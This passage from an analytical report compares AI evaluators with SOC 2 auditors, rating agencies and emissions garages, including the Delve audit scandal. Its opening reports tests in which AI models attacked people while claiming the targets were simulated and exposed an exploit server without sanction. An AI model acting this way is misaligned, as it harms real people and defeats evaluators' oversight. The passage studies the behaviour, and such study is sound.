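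OpenAI described a less serious case in which Sol made a server inside the test reachable from the public internet. The server held code for exploiting a known software flaw. OpenAI stressed that the setup had not worked and that there was no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server, but it also explained why AISI had considered the action unsanctioned.

The accounts differ more over what the behaviour means. AISI was at first unsure how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers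 found similar results in models from other developers, and they recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By that standard, AISI's result for Astra matters even though Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real.

Anthropic and AISI (2026) published their investigations on the same day in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested. A developer would naturally prefer the training explanation. The tests so far cannot separate the two, so crediting training alone would be overconfident even if that turned out to be true.

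### What outsiders do not get to see

All these comparisons exist because a developer gave an outsider access or chose to publish something awkward. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The release came about a month after AISI disclosed the July incident, though the timing does not establish a connection. As a result, nobody could compare what Anthropic said about the model at launch with an AISI test of it.

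Developers can also leave out some of their own results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings. Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on a public leaderboard, and anyone who saw only the published score could not have taken the other variants' scores into account. A developer could likewise run many safety tests and report only those that went well. Every figure in its system card could then be correct, and an outsider who repeated the published tests would confirm them.

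A reader could treat a missing test as a bad sign, much as the buyers in Lizzeri's model assumed that uncertified products were worthless. This inference works only if readers know which tests a developer would normally have reported, and developers change their tests too often for most readers to know. The available comparisons of safety claims with independent results also come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta joined them in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, but outsiders have published much less about how those two companies' claims compare. If the developers that allow outside checks are the more careful ones, the errors found so far understate how optimistic the industry as a whole has been.

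## Whether people blame one evaluator or all of them

When people learn that an evaluator has been lenient, they may start to doubt its competitors too (spillover) or turn to them as the safer choice (contrast). We would expect spillover if the argument from shared labels is right, because relying parties cannot tell evaluators apart, and contrast if the argument from reputation is right. Both can happen at once, since a customer may leave a disgraced auditor for its rival but still trust the rival less than before.

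The market for security audits has faced this question since March 2026, when an anonymous writer accused the American start-up Delve of supplying near-identical security reports that accounting firms then signed without proper checks. Delve, whose customers include many AI companies, denied it. The case is unusually close to AI auditing because some firms that produce security reports, such as Schellman, now also sell AI assurance.

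### What a SOC 2 report is

American software companies that store customers' data usually use a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report to convince those customers that the data will be safe. For the report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls, such as its limits on who can open customer records. These reports date from 2011, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for them. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months.

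The company describes its own systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor has to choose and run the tests, then write the results and the overall opinion. If someone else writes the auditor's part, the report is no longer independent evidence.

The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* says that vendors promise SOC 2 "compliance" in weeks or even hours, although accountants never use that word in a SOC 2 examination. Accountants write the reports for readers who know enough about the system to interpret the findings, and companies share them only with such readers, so outsiders can seldom compare two reports. Each report identifies the firm that signed it, but many customers ask only whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report, so the name works as a label shared by all the firms.

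Dozens of software vendors now help companies gather the evidence. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so they refer their customers to firms that can. A small accounting firm may then depend on one vendor for much of its business, and the vendor wants quick results. This resembles the issuer-pays problem, except that an intermediary influences which auditor the company chooses.

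### The allegations against Delve and its denial

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and investors later valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve promised to use AI to prepare companies for an audit in days. In December 2025, someone warned hundreds of its customers by email that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. An employee of one of those customers then investigated with people from several others.

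DeepDelver (2026), a pseudonymous author, alleges in *Delve* that the company Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and that the accounting firms merely signed them. Of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 included the same sentence about software that scans devices for threats, and 492 repeated the same grammatical mistake.

The test results are stronger evidence than the shared wording. All 259 Type II reports in the leak said that the auditor could not test one control because the company had made no significant changes to its staff or their roles. The reports gave similar reasons for not testing three other controls, for example that no customer had left. If each company had a 95% chance of making no significant staff changes during the period, the chance that all 259 made none would be about two in a million. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions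 before the customer had described its own systems.

Delve replied in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it did not issue reports. It said that it gave customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then tested the controls independently and issued the final reports. It added that the auditors supplied the templates, and that overlap was to be expected because most companies adopt the same standard controls.

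This is a reasonable explanation for identical descriptions of controls. It explains less well why the drafts contained identical results for tests that nobody could yet have carried out. An auditor could in principle still have replaced those results after doing the work, so the drafts alone do not show what the auditors did. The best evidence would be a comparison of the auditors' working papers with the reports they signed.

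DeepDelver is not a neutral witness either. The writer had lost business deals after customers asked for proof of security measures that the writer's company did not have. The writer also admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and did not tell buyers. These admissions are embarrassing, which makes parts of the account more believable, but they also show that the writer had a reason to blame Delve.

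Delve's second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. In it, chief executive Kaushik conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered every active customer a free new audit, removed some accounting firms from its network and halted any automation involved in the audits. Kaushik still denied the main allegations. He said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data and used it for a smear campaign. His account, if true, bears on the source's motives, but the stolen documents could still be genuine.

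By December 2026, no court, regulator or professional body appeared to have published a finding on whether Delve or its auditors broke the rules. The public reaction to these unproven allegations is still evidence about trust, because customers had to decide what to do before anyone established the facts.

### How customers and rivals reacted

Investors were the first to distance themselves from Delve. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the two had parted ways. Insight Partners, which led Delve's largest funding round, deleted posts about the investment and later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*.

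Some customers also left Delve. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Wispr Flow and 11x, two AI companies, announced moves to rival platforms. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, decided to repeat its SOC 2 examination and ISO 27001 certification. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, wrote that the company would use Vanta, Delve's much larger competitor, and look for independent auditors. These customers blamed Delve and kept using the certifications, as the reputation argument predicts.

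Others stayed, at least at first. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* argued that the company's security controls existed whether or not anyone had verified them properly. It also noted that Scape's auditor, Accorp, one of the firms DeepDelver accuses, had been through the AICPA's peer review, in which one accounting firm checks the work of another. Scape answered doubts about one credential by pointing to a second that its customers would also have to take on trust.

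Vanta's growth is the best available sign of whether rivals gained. Sacra's investor research report *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* (2026) estimates that Vanta's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in April 2026, up from $250 million at the end of 2025 and, based on Sacra's growth rate, about $178 million in April 2025. Revenue therefore grew by 20% in the four months to April 2026, compared with an average of about 19% per four months over the previous eight months. If Vanta gained from the scandal, the gain is too small to see in these estimates. The estimates also cover only a few weeks after the allegations, and Delve was so much smaller than Vanta that the gain might not have been visible even if all of Delve's customers had switched to Vanta.

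Businesses that sell security audits, or help others get them, commented on the wider market. Probo, a rival vendor, complained in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) that careful and careless vendors get the same stamp. In August, RISCPoint warned in *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) that the whole market was repeating the mistakes that destroyed Andersen, Enron's auditor. The accounting firm KPMG, in *Beyond the Checkbox*, asked companies how confident they were in their SOC 2 reports and pointed to new entrants in the audit market.

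All of them have an interest in giving these warnings, since each would benefit if customers came to think that cheaper competitors were unreliable. The warnings can also cause spillover, even though they are meant to draw a contrast. To set itself apart, a careful auditor has to tell customers that many SOC 2 reports are poor. A customer who believes this but doesn't know which auditors are careful has a new reason to doubt all of them.

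Scytale, another vendor, took the opposite position. In June, it sent billboards and an illuminated truck around New York's technology week to remind start-ups that buyers would ask for SOC 2 (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). Scytale helps companies prepare for SOC 2, so its campaign is weak evidence of how buyers felt, but the campaign would have made little sense if buyers had stopped asking.

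### The AICPA's warnings and closer peer review

Accountants had worried about the shared label before anyone accused Delve publicly. In February 2026 Jeff Krull of the accounting firm Baker Tilly told the Journal of Accountancy that people would post the one bad report on social media even if there were 100 good ones. Terry O'Brien of Schellman described firms whose reports differed only in the client's logo. Both work for firms with cheaper competitors, and the AICPA, which publishes the journal, owns the SOC trademarks.

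After the allegations, the AICPA announced that it would act against members if investigators found that they had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or failed to enrol in peer review. Pearlman describes this notice in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* and points out that a new firm can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled before anyone has checked its work, because its first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Pearlman's employer sells tools for assessing suppliers, but anyone can verify the timing in the rules. Later reviews take place every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025).

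The AICPA then changed how reviewers examine firms that issue SOC 2 reports. From 1 June, its staff planned to identify reviews already scheduled and contact each review team's leader early. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a single file is often not enough. If a firm seems to work implausibly fast, reviewers may compare about five engagements from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests suggest that the firm did not adapt its work to each client, and reviewers can then classify the engagements as failing professional standards.

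Comparing reports matters because a copied one can look good on its own. Checking more files also helps when only some of the work is careless. If a firm does one engagement in ten badly, checking five files instead of one raises a reviewer's chance of finding a bad one from 10% to 41%.

The AICPA does not name Delve in its guidance, but it implicitly accepts part of the argument from shared labels by examining every firm in this line of work more closely. It would have less reason to do so if the problem were confined to one start-up and its auditors. Careful firms will bear some of the burden. The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of quality. The badge would help careful auditors stand out if careless ones could not get it.

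### Whether people trust SOC 2 reports less

There appear to be no published data showing that buyers in general trust SOC 2 reports less than they did before March. Measuring this would require asking similar buyers the same question before and after the allegations, such as how often they accept a report without asking for further proof.

The security company Sophos commissioned the closest thing to such a survey, which covered 5,000 IT decision-makers in 17 countries. Only 5% said that both they and their organisation fully trusted their security vendors, according to Sophos' *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026* (2026). Sophos' *The high cost of low trust* reports that verifiable evidence, which includes third-party certifications, was the most important source of trust. The survey had no questions about SOC 2 and took place only once, so it cannot show a fall in trust. Sophos also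 has a commercial interest in the subject.

Other commentators have mainly given advice. Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) argued in May that companies should not treat a SOC 2 report as a box to tick. In the same month, Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) went further and blamed the system as a whole. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies could be liable if they relied on flawed certifications, which gives them a reason to read the reports more carefully. These pieces show that some professionals drew general conclusions from the case, but they don't show how many buyers did the same.

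Sales figures are a poor measure of trust. Suppose 100 companies require a SOC 2 report from their suppliers, and 80 of them accept it without further questions. If a scandal reduces that number to 50 but all 100 still require the report, auditors will sell as many reports as before, even though fewer companies trust the reports. Partnoy's argument about certificates that people need whether or not they believe them therefore also applies when private contracts require the certificate.

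DeepDelver's experience suggests that buyers were divided well before the scandal. Quite a few large companies never looked at the report and only wanted it for their files, so they had little trust to lose. Others did not accept it as proof of good security and already asked for the underlying evidence. A scandal would most affect the buyers in between, who relied on the report and read the news.

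### What happened to innocent firms in earlier scandals

Economists have measured spillover more precisely after product scandals. These studies concern manufacturers, not evaluators, but they show how buyers treat a firm when another member of its group has done something wrong.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) used a model of demand for cars to estimate how many American sales the other German makes, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, lost because of the scandal. They estimated the loss at about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2 billion.

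Bachmann and colleagues also separated the causes of the other German carmakers' losses. Most of the loss came from damage to the reputation they shared with Volkswagen, and data on internet searches and social media supported this interpretation. Some buyers also turned away from diesel cars of any make, which added to the loss. Some of Volkswagen's customers switched to BMW or Mercedes-Benz, which reduced it, but this contrast effect was smaller than the spillover.

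Buyers who grew suspicious of other German cars may have been reasonable. When companies share engineers, suppliers and commercial pressures, misconduct at one is some evidence of misconduct at the others. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims about its own diesel emissions, without admitting liability.

The Chinese dairy scandal of 2008 is a clearer test, because inspectors examined many of the firms. Producers had sold milk containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted milk appear richer in protein, and the contaminated milk poisoned many infants. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2022) combines export records for individual firms with the government's inspection reports. Exports by the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the trend for Chinese industry. The effect on firms without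 contaminated products was 64% as large.

Firms that had passed the government's inspections did no better than firms that inspectors had never visited. Foreign buyers may not have known the results, or may have doubted the inspectors because the contamination had happened under their supervision. Similarly, an honest evaluator might hope to recover from a scandal by getting an outside body to approve its work, but the approval will not help much if people don't know about the outside body or blame it for the scandal.

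The harm was smaller in countries where people had better information about who was involved, which is consistent with the argument from reputation. New exporters were more vulnerable than established ones. This fits Tirole's model, in which newcomers inherit the suspicion that older members of the group have earned.

A scandal can also spread by type of product more than by company. American regulators recalled an unusual number of toys and other children's products in 2007, many of them because of lead paint or small magnets. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, used sales data from shops to study which toys people bought that Christmas. The types of toy involved in the recalls sold worse than other types, even when the manufacturer had recalled nothing. But manufacturers that had recalled one type of toy did not suffer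 a comparable loss on their other types.

So parents seem to have thought more about the kind of toy than about the company. By analogy, a lapse in one firm's cybersecurity audit might damage the credibility of other firms' cybersecurity audits more than that of its own financial audits. A large accounting firm could then lose less from a careless AI audit than a specialist that audits only AI. A strict specialist might even lose more than the large firm that made the mistake.

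### Less blame without better conduct

An industry can try to limit spillover by setting a common standard. At the end of the 1980s, the American chemical industry's main trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a code of conduct for safety and the environment. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984.

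Barnett and King measured spillover by looking at share prices after chemical accidents. If an accident at one company makes investors expect trouble for the rest, such as stricter regulation, the other companies' shares should fall too. They did fall, but by less after the industry began its self-regulation program, Responsible Care. This appears to support the idea that an industry can protect its reputation commons by regulating itself.

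*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used official records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. The code had no outside inspections or serious penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from membership without doing much of what the code required.

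The two studies suggest that a shared standard can reduce the blame that spreads between firms without making them safer. Other changes might also explain why investors reacted less. For example, the government began to publish each plant's emissions at around the same time, which would have made it easier to tell clean companies from dirty ones. If this was the main cause, investors reacted less because they had become better at judging companies separately, and Responsible Care contributed little.

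The distinction matters for AI evaluators, who may adopt a common code of practice. If a lapse by one evaluator then does less damage to the others, relying parties may have learned to tell evaluators apart, or the code may have reassured people who still know nothing about how each evaluator works. In the second case, the strict evaluators would be better off, but their readers would be no better informed.

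### How people generalise about AI

People may generalise more readily about AI systems than about humans. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total. They told some participants that an algorithm had made a mistake in a public service, such as the allocation of benefits, and told others that a person had made it. Participants then judged how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to fail.

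Participants held one algorithm's failure against other algorithms more than they held one person's failure against other people. They saw AI systems as more alike than people are, so they took one system's mistake as better evidence about the rest. Dislike of algorithms alone did not explain the difference.

If one certified model caused serious harm, the public might doubt other certified models, even those approved by different evaluators. This doubt would be partly reasonable, because developers train their leading models in similar ways. When Järviniemi and colleagues studied Mythos 5's attacks in simulations, they found similar behaviour in models from other companies. But the doubt could harm a developer that had avoided a fault its competitors shared.

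The experiments do not show that people would generalise from one evaluator to another. Participants were less inclined to generalise from a person's mistake than from an AI system's, and a fault missed by a human auditor is a person's mistake. However, as evaluators hand more of their testing to AI agents, people might start to see the evaluators as interchangeable too. The participants were also reacting to short descriptions, and an insurer with money at stake would have more reason to find out whether two systems were alike.

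Experiments on AI labels have tested the simpler question of whether a label increases trust. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased their trust in the system and their willingness to use it. The effect was stronger when the stakes were high. These results do not show what happens to that trust when one of the auditors behind the label turns out to be lenient.

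Researchers could easily test this directly by showing all participants the same favourable audit of an AI model and telling half of them that a different auditor had approved an unsafe model. They could also vary whether the two auditors used the same label. If trust in the audit fell only when the auditors shared a label, the shared label would be the cause. If it fell equally in both cases, people would be drawing a conclusion about AI auditors as a whole, and separate labels would not help.

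### What decides between spillover and contrast

When one evaluator is found to be lenient, whether a strict evaluator loses or gains credibility depends first on how readers explain the leniency. In a hypothetical market, readers initially think any evaluator has a 10% chance of being lenient, and then learn that one of them is. If this was an isolated failure, the chance for each of the others stays at 10%. If market-wide pressures caused it, the chance rises to 40%. Readers who consider the two explanations equally likely will put the chance at 25%.

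They can then read a particular evaluator's work closely, which might satisfy them for 95% of strict evaluators but only 30% of lenient ones. If they are satisfied, the chance that this evaluator is lenient falls from 25% to 9.5%, slightly below its level before the scandal.

| Readers' view of the cause | Chance that another evaluator is lenient | Chance after its work passes a check |
|---|---|---|
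| Certainly isolated | 10% | 3% |
| Equally likely to be isolated or common | 25% | 10% |
| Certainly common to the market | 40% | 17% |

Readers who never check will trust every remaining evaluator less unless they are sure that the lapse was isolated. Those who do check may trust a strict evaluator more than they did before. The same scandal can therefore cause spillover among the general public and contrast among professional buyers.

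People need to know an evaluator's name before they can check it. A SOC 2 report includes the auditor's name, but a supplier may mention on its website only that it has a report. Similarly, an AI developer may disclose only that it has an external auditor.

The more alike two evaluators are, the more readers can learn about one from a lapse by the other. Delve defended its auditors by saying that other compliance platforms used them too. If that is right, customers of those platforms have good reason to ask who signed their own reports, and some of the spillover of blame would be justified. Several AI evaluators depend on the same few developers for access, and they often have only days or weeks for their tests. A lapse caused by such conditions should make readers more cautious about every evaluator that works under them, whereas a bribe or a forged result would reveal much less about the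 others.

The hardest condition to meet in AI is the opportunity to check. The Journal of Accountancy recommends that SOC 2 customers ask how many people work for the auditor, how long the examination took and whether the tests fit the supplier's business. A reader of an AI audit can ask similar questions about staff and time, but the most informative evidence may be missing. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR found most useful. If another evaluator had a scandal, METR could point to its own record and methods, but it would need the developer's permission to show doubtful readers the redacted evidence.

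## Whether lenient evaluators lose clients or gain them

Credit rating agencies have long argued that leniency loses them clients, because clients abandon an evaluator once readers stop believing it. The same may hold for AI developers, but if they prefer whichever evaluator is easiest to satisfy, strict evaluators will lose clients even when everyone respects their work. Nobody appears to have systematically studied how AI developers choose evaluators, so the evidence comes from the older markets for car inspections, credit ratings and company audits.

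### What New York drivers did after a failed test

In New York State, private garages do the required emissions test. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Most of them also repair cars. An owner whose car fails can have it retested at another garage, and a pass from any garage is equally valid.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests carried out at 11,423 garages and other facilities from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars had failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Failing a car might bring a garage some immediate repair work, but a loyal customer is worth more. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of what garages charge for such work is typically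 gross profit.

To find out whether garages responded to this pressure, Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, adjusting for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, this means slightly more than one in every hundred failing cars would pass instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to the sixth.

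| Cars or garages | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| All cars | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |
| Garages testing for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Garages testing for a year or less | +0.29 |

The difference between older and newer cars suggests cheating. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but this also clears several indicators that take many miles of driving to set again. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars built before 2001 and only one on later cars, so erasing faults worked better on the older ones. An honest explanation, such as better repairs in busy areas, would have to apply to cars from 2000 but not to cars from 2001.

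Garages also seem to have favoured the customers most likely to leave. Owners of luxury cars switched garages less often, and competition did not raise the pass rates of those cars. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other testing facilities were nearby.

Bennett and colleagues' figures give only mixed support to their argument that new garages lead a "race to the bottom". With no rivals nearby, new garages had a pass rate 0.96 percentage points lower than established ones. Each rival within 0.2 miles narrowed this gap by 0.22 points, so a new garage would be the more lenient only if it had at least five such rivals, and the average number was 1.6.

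The study's main weakness is that it infers leniency from pass rates instead of measuring how much the cars polluted. It is still unusually direct evidence that strict evaluators lose clients. It comes from a market where a pass is worth the same to the driver whichever garage issues it, and where the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the driver chooses.

### Fitch's growth and the dispute about its effects

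A company that borrows money has more reason than a driver to care whether people believe its evaluator, because investors who distrust a rating can demand a higher interest rate. Competition between rating agencies might therefore reward accuracy, and American legislators and regulators had long called for more competition.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this idea using the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether Moody's and S&P rated companies differently where Fitch had gained more business.

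When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself in other years, the estimate fell to one in nine and was weakly significant. The effect was stronger for heavily indebted companies, which care more about their ratings.

Ratings also became worse at separating risky borrowers from safe ones. After allowing for other influences on what a bond paid investors, ratings explained 14% of the remaining variation where Fitch's share was low and 8% where it was high. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative ratings (below BBB−) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better ratings. When its share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

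Becker and Milbourn think competition left each rating agency with less future profit to protect. But the agencies' business was growing quickly. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, so it had more to lose. Becker and Milbourn reply that most of the growth came from complex securities, which they did not study, and that competition still lowers the value of a reputation in a market of any given size.

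Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the borrower refuses to pay for the rating. However, there are signs that disappointed borrowers turned to Fitch. The bonds it rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, and Fitch's own ratings were about 0.2 steps higher than theirs for the same bonds.

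Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding about rating levels. They found no relation between Fitch's growth and ratings once they allowed for unobserved features of each industry that might affect both. For example, companies in an industry might have been becoming safer in ways their accounts did not yet show. They would then have deserved better ratings, and Fitch might also have found it easier to win their business.

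Becker and Milbourn anticipated part of this objection. They compared Fitch's share with several measures of each industry's borrowing and profits, and only one of 25 estimates was weakly significant, fewer than chance alone would produce. But these tests cannot rule out an unmeasured cause, so the rise in ratings is doubtful. The loss of accuracy needs a separate explanation, although the evidence for it relies on the same measure of competition.

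*Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, a later review by Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), reports mixed evidence for corporate bonds but a strong association between competition and inflated ratings for complex securities. It also describes a study by Covitz and Harrison of about 2,000 rating changes from 1997 to 2002. If an agency delayed a downgrade to please a large client, investors would often mark down the bond before the agency acted. Covitz and Harrison found that investors anticipated downgrades less for large issuers than for others, so the agencies do not seem to have delayed downgrades for large clients.

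Evidence from other countries is also mixed. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) reports that its researchers studied companies in many countries and found that global agencies inflated ratings more after losing market power. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. But the two agencies gave lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency that seems to have been relatively lenient, gained share. Competition from a lenient rival therefore does not always make established agencies more lenient.

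### How a stricter agency won clients

When S&P began rating insurance companies in the late 1980s, it attracted clients by being stricter than A.M. Best, which had dominated the business for decades. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, explain why some insurers wanted a second, stricter rating.

Suppose insurers' financial strength is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the established agency gives an A to every insurer above 70. Buyers who see an A expect an average strength of 85, so an insurer at 95 looks no better than one at 71. If a new agency gives an A only to insurers above 90, the insurer at 95 can show it belongs to a group averaging 95. It will pay for the second rating if buyers reward it enough for the difference. An insurer at 71 would gain nothing from the stricter agency and would not hire it.

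To test the idea, Doherty and colleagues estimated each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They used published accounts and a record of which insurers had failed, so the estimate did not depend on either agency's ratings. From 1989 to 1998, this chance was 56% lower for the average insurer rated by S&P than for the average one rated by A.M. Best. The two agencies' average ratings were very similar, which means that S&P required insurers to be stronger for the same grade. When both agencies rated an insurer, S&P gave the lower rating in 38% of cases and the higher one in 4%.

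S&P grew despite this strictness, from full ratings of only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the decade. A.M. Best also began to reveal more. In 1992 it divided its top grade in two, so that buyers could tell the strongest insurers from other strong ones. This is close to what Lizzeri's model predicts when certifiers compete.

The comparison depends on how Doherty and colleagues matched the two agencies' grades, since the agencies may not mean the same thing by "excellent". The gap in strength also narrowed as S&P took on more clients, and by 2000 it was no longer statistically significant. S&P may have relaxed its standards, or weaker insurers may have started to hire it and received the lower grades they deserved.

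S&P had several advantages that a new evaluator might lack. It had rated company debt since the early twentieth century, while A.M. Best had drawn criticism after a crisis in liability insurance and a series of natural disasters that bankrupted many insurers. Many buyers also cared about ratings, because brokers often would not recommend an insurer to a business if A.M. Best rated it below A−. A strong insurer could therefore win business by proving its strength, whereas a driver with a clean car gains nothing from a demanding emissions test.

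In 1991, S&P also began publishing unrequested ratings of insurers, based only on public data, and at first it gave none of these insurers more than BBB. Demand for its paid ratings grew after it lifted this limit in late 1994. The free ratings made S&P better known, but they could also have pressured insurers to pay for a full assessment that might earn them a higher grade.

### What happened to auditors after a scandal

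New York's garages and the agencies that rated corporate bonds mostly faced ordinary competitive pressure. Accounting scandals show how clients respond when everybody knows that an evaluator has failed.

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. On 10 January 2002 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, admitted that staff had destroyed a significant number of documents about Enron. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that shares in Andersen's other clients did worse than expected over the next three days, and that clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, did worst. If investors valued companies less because Andersen had audited them, those companies had a good reason to leave Andersen.

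Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) reexamined the episode and concluded that other news explained the fall. Such news is a serious problem for any study of share prices over a few days. Houston is also a centre of the oil and gas business, so the shares of companies there may fall together for reasons unrelated to their auditor.

Andersen lost its clients in 2002, but its collapse is poor evidence that reputation alone drove them away. The US Justice Department indicted the firm in March, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. Clients that left in the spring may have doubted Andersen's work, or only whether the firm would survive to sign the next audit.

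American share prices are also hard to interpret because investors can sue an auditor when an audit fails. If the auditor goes bankrupt, investors lose a possible source of compensation, so its clients' shares may fall even if nobody thinks worse of its audits. Economists therefore looked at Germany and Japan, where shareholders had much less chance of winning damages from auditors.

In 2002, ComROAD, a German technology company audited by KPMG, turned out to have invented most of its sales. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) found that shares of KPMG's other clients fell by about 3% around the main events of the scandal, after adjusting for market movements. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year. Because lawsuits posed little threat to KPMG, its clients' share losses look like clearer evidence of reputational damage than those of Andersen's clients.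 But the study covers only one scandal, and other news can also affect share prices over a few days.

In May 2006 the Japanese regulator ordered ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, to suspend much of its audit work for two months. The firm had approved the accounts of Kanebo, a cosmetics company that had committed a large fraud. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left after the suspension. Large and fast-growing companies were more likely to leave, presumably because they depended more on investors' trust.

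Three-quarters of the clients stayed, even though the regulator had publicly punished the firm. Some of the others may also have left because the suspended firm could not do their work. The German and Japanese cases support the argument from reputation, but the damage to the auditors was limited and came only after a large fraud had become public.

### How S&P returned to a market that had shut it out

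Clients can also leave an evaluator for disrupting a deal. In July 2011, S&P was about to rate a new "fusion" security, a bundle of loans on large and small commercial properties. After questions from investors, it found inconsistencies in its method and withdrew its preliminary ratings. The deal collapsed, and issuers and investors were unhappy. For more than a year, S&P received no work on fusion securities, which made up about a third of the market for bonds backed by commercial property loans.

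Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*, studied how S&P tried to win the business back. Several agencies usually rate each slice of these securities, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same slices. After the episode, S&P's ratings rose by 0.1 to 0.3 steps relative to the others. If each difference were exactly one step, S&P would have rated between one and three slices in every ten more generously.

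The increase was larger for big deals and for issuers that sold many securities, which were probably the most valuable clients. S&P did not become more generous towards other commercial property securities, where it had not lost business, so it is less likely that S&P had simply become more optimistic about commercial property.

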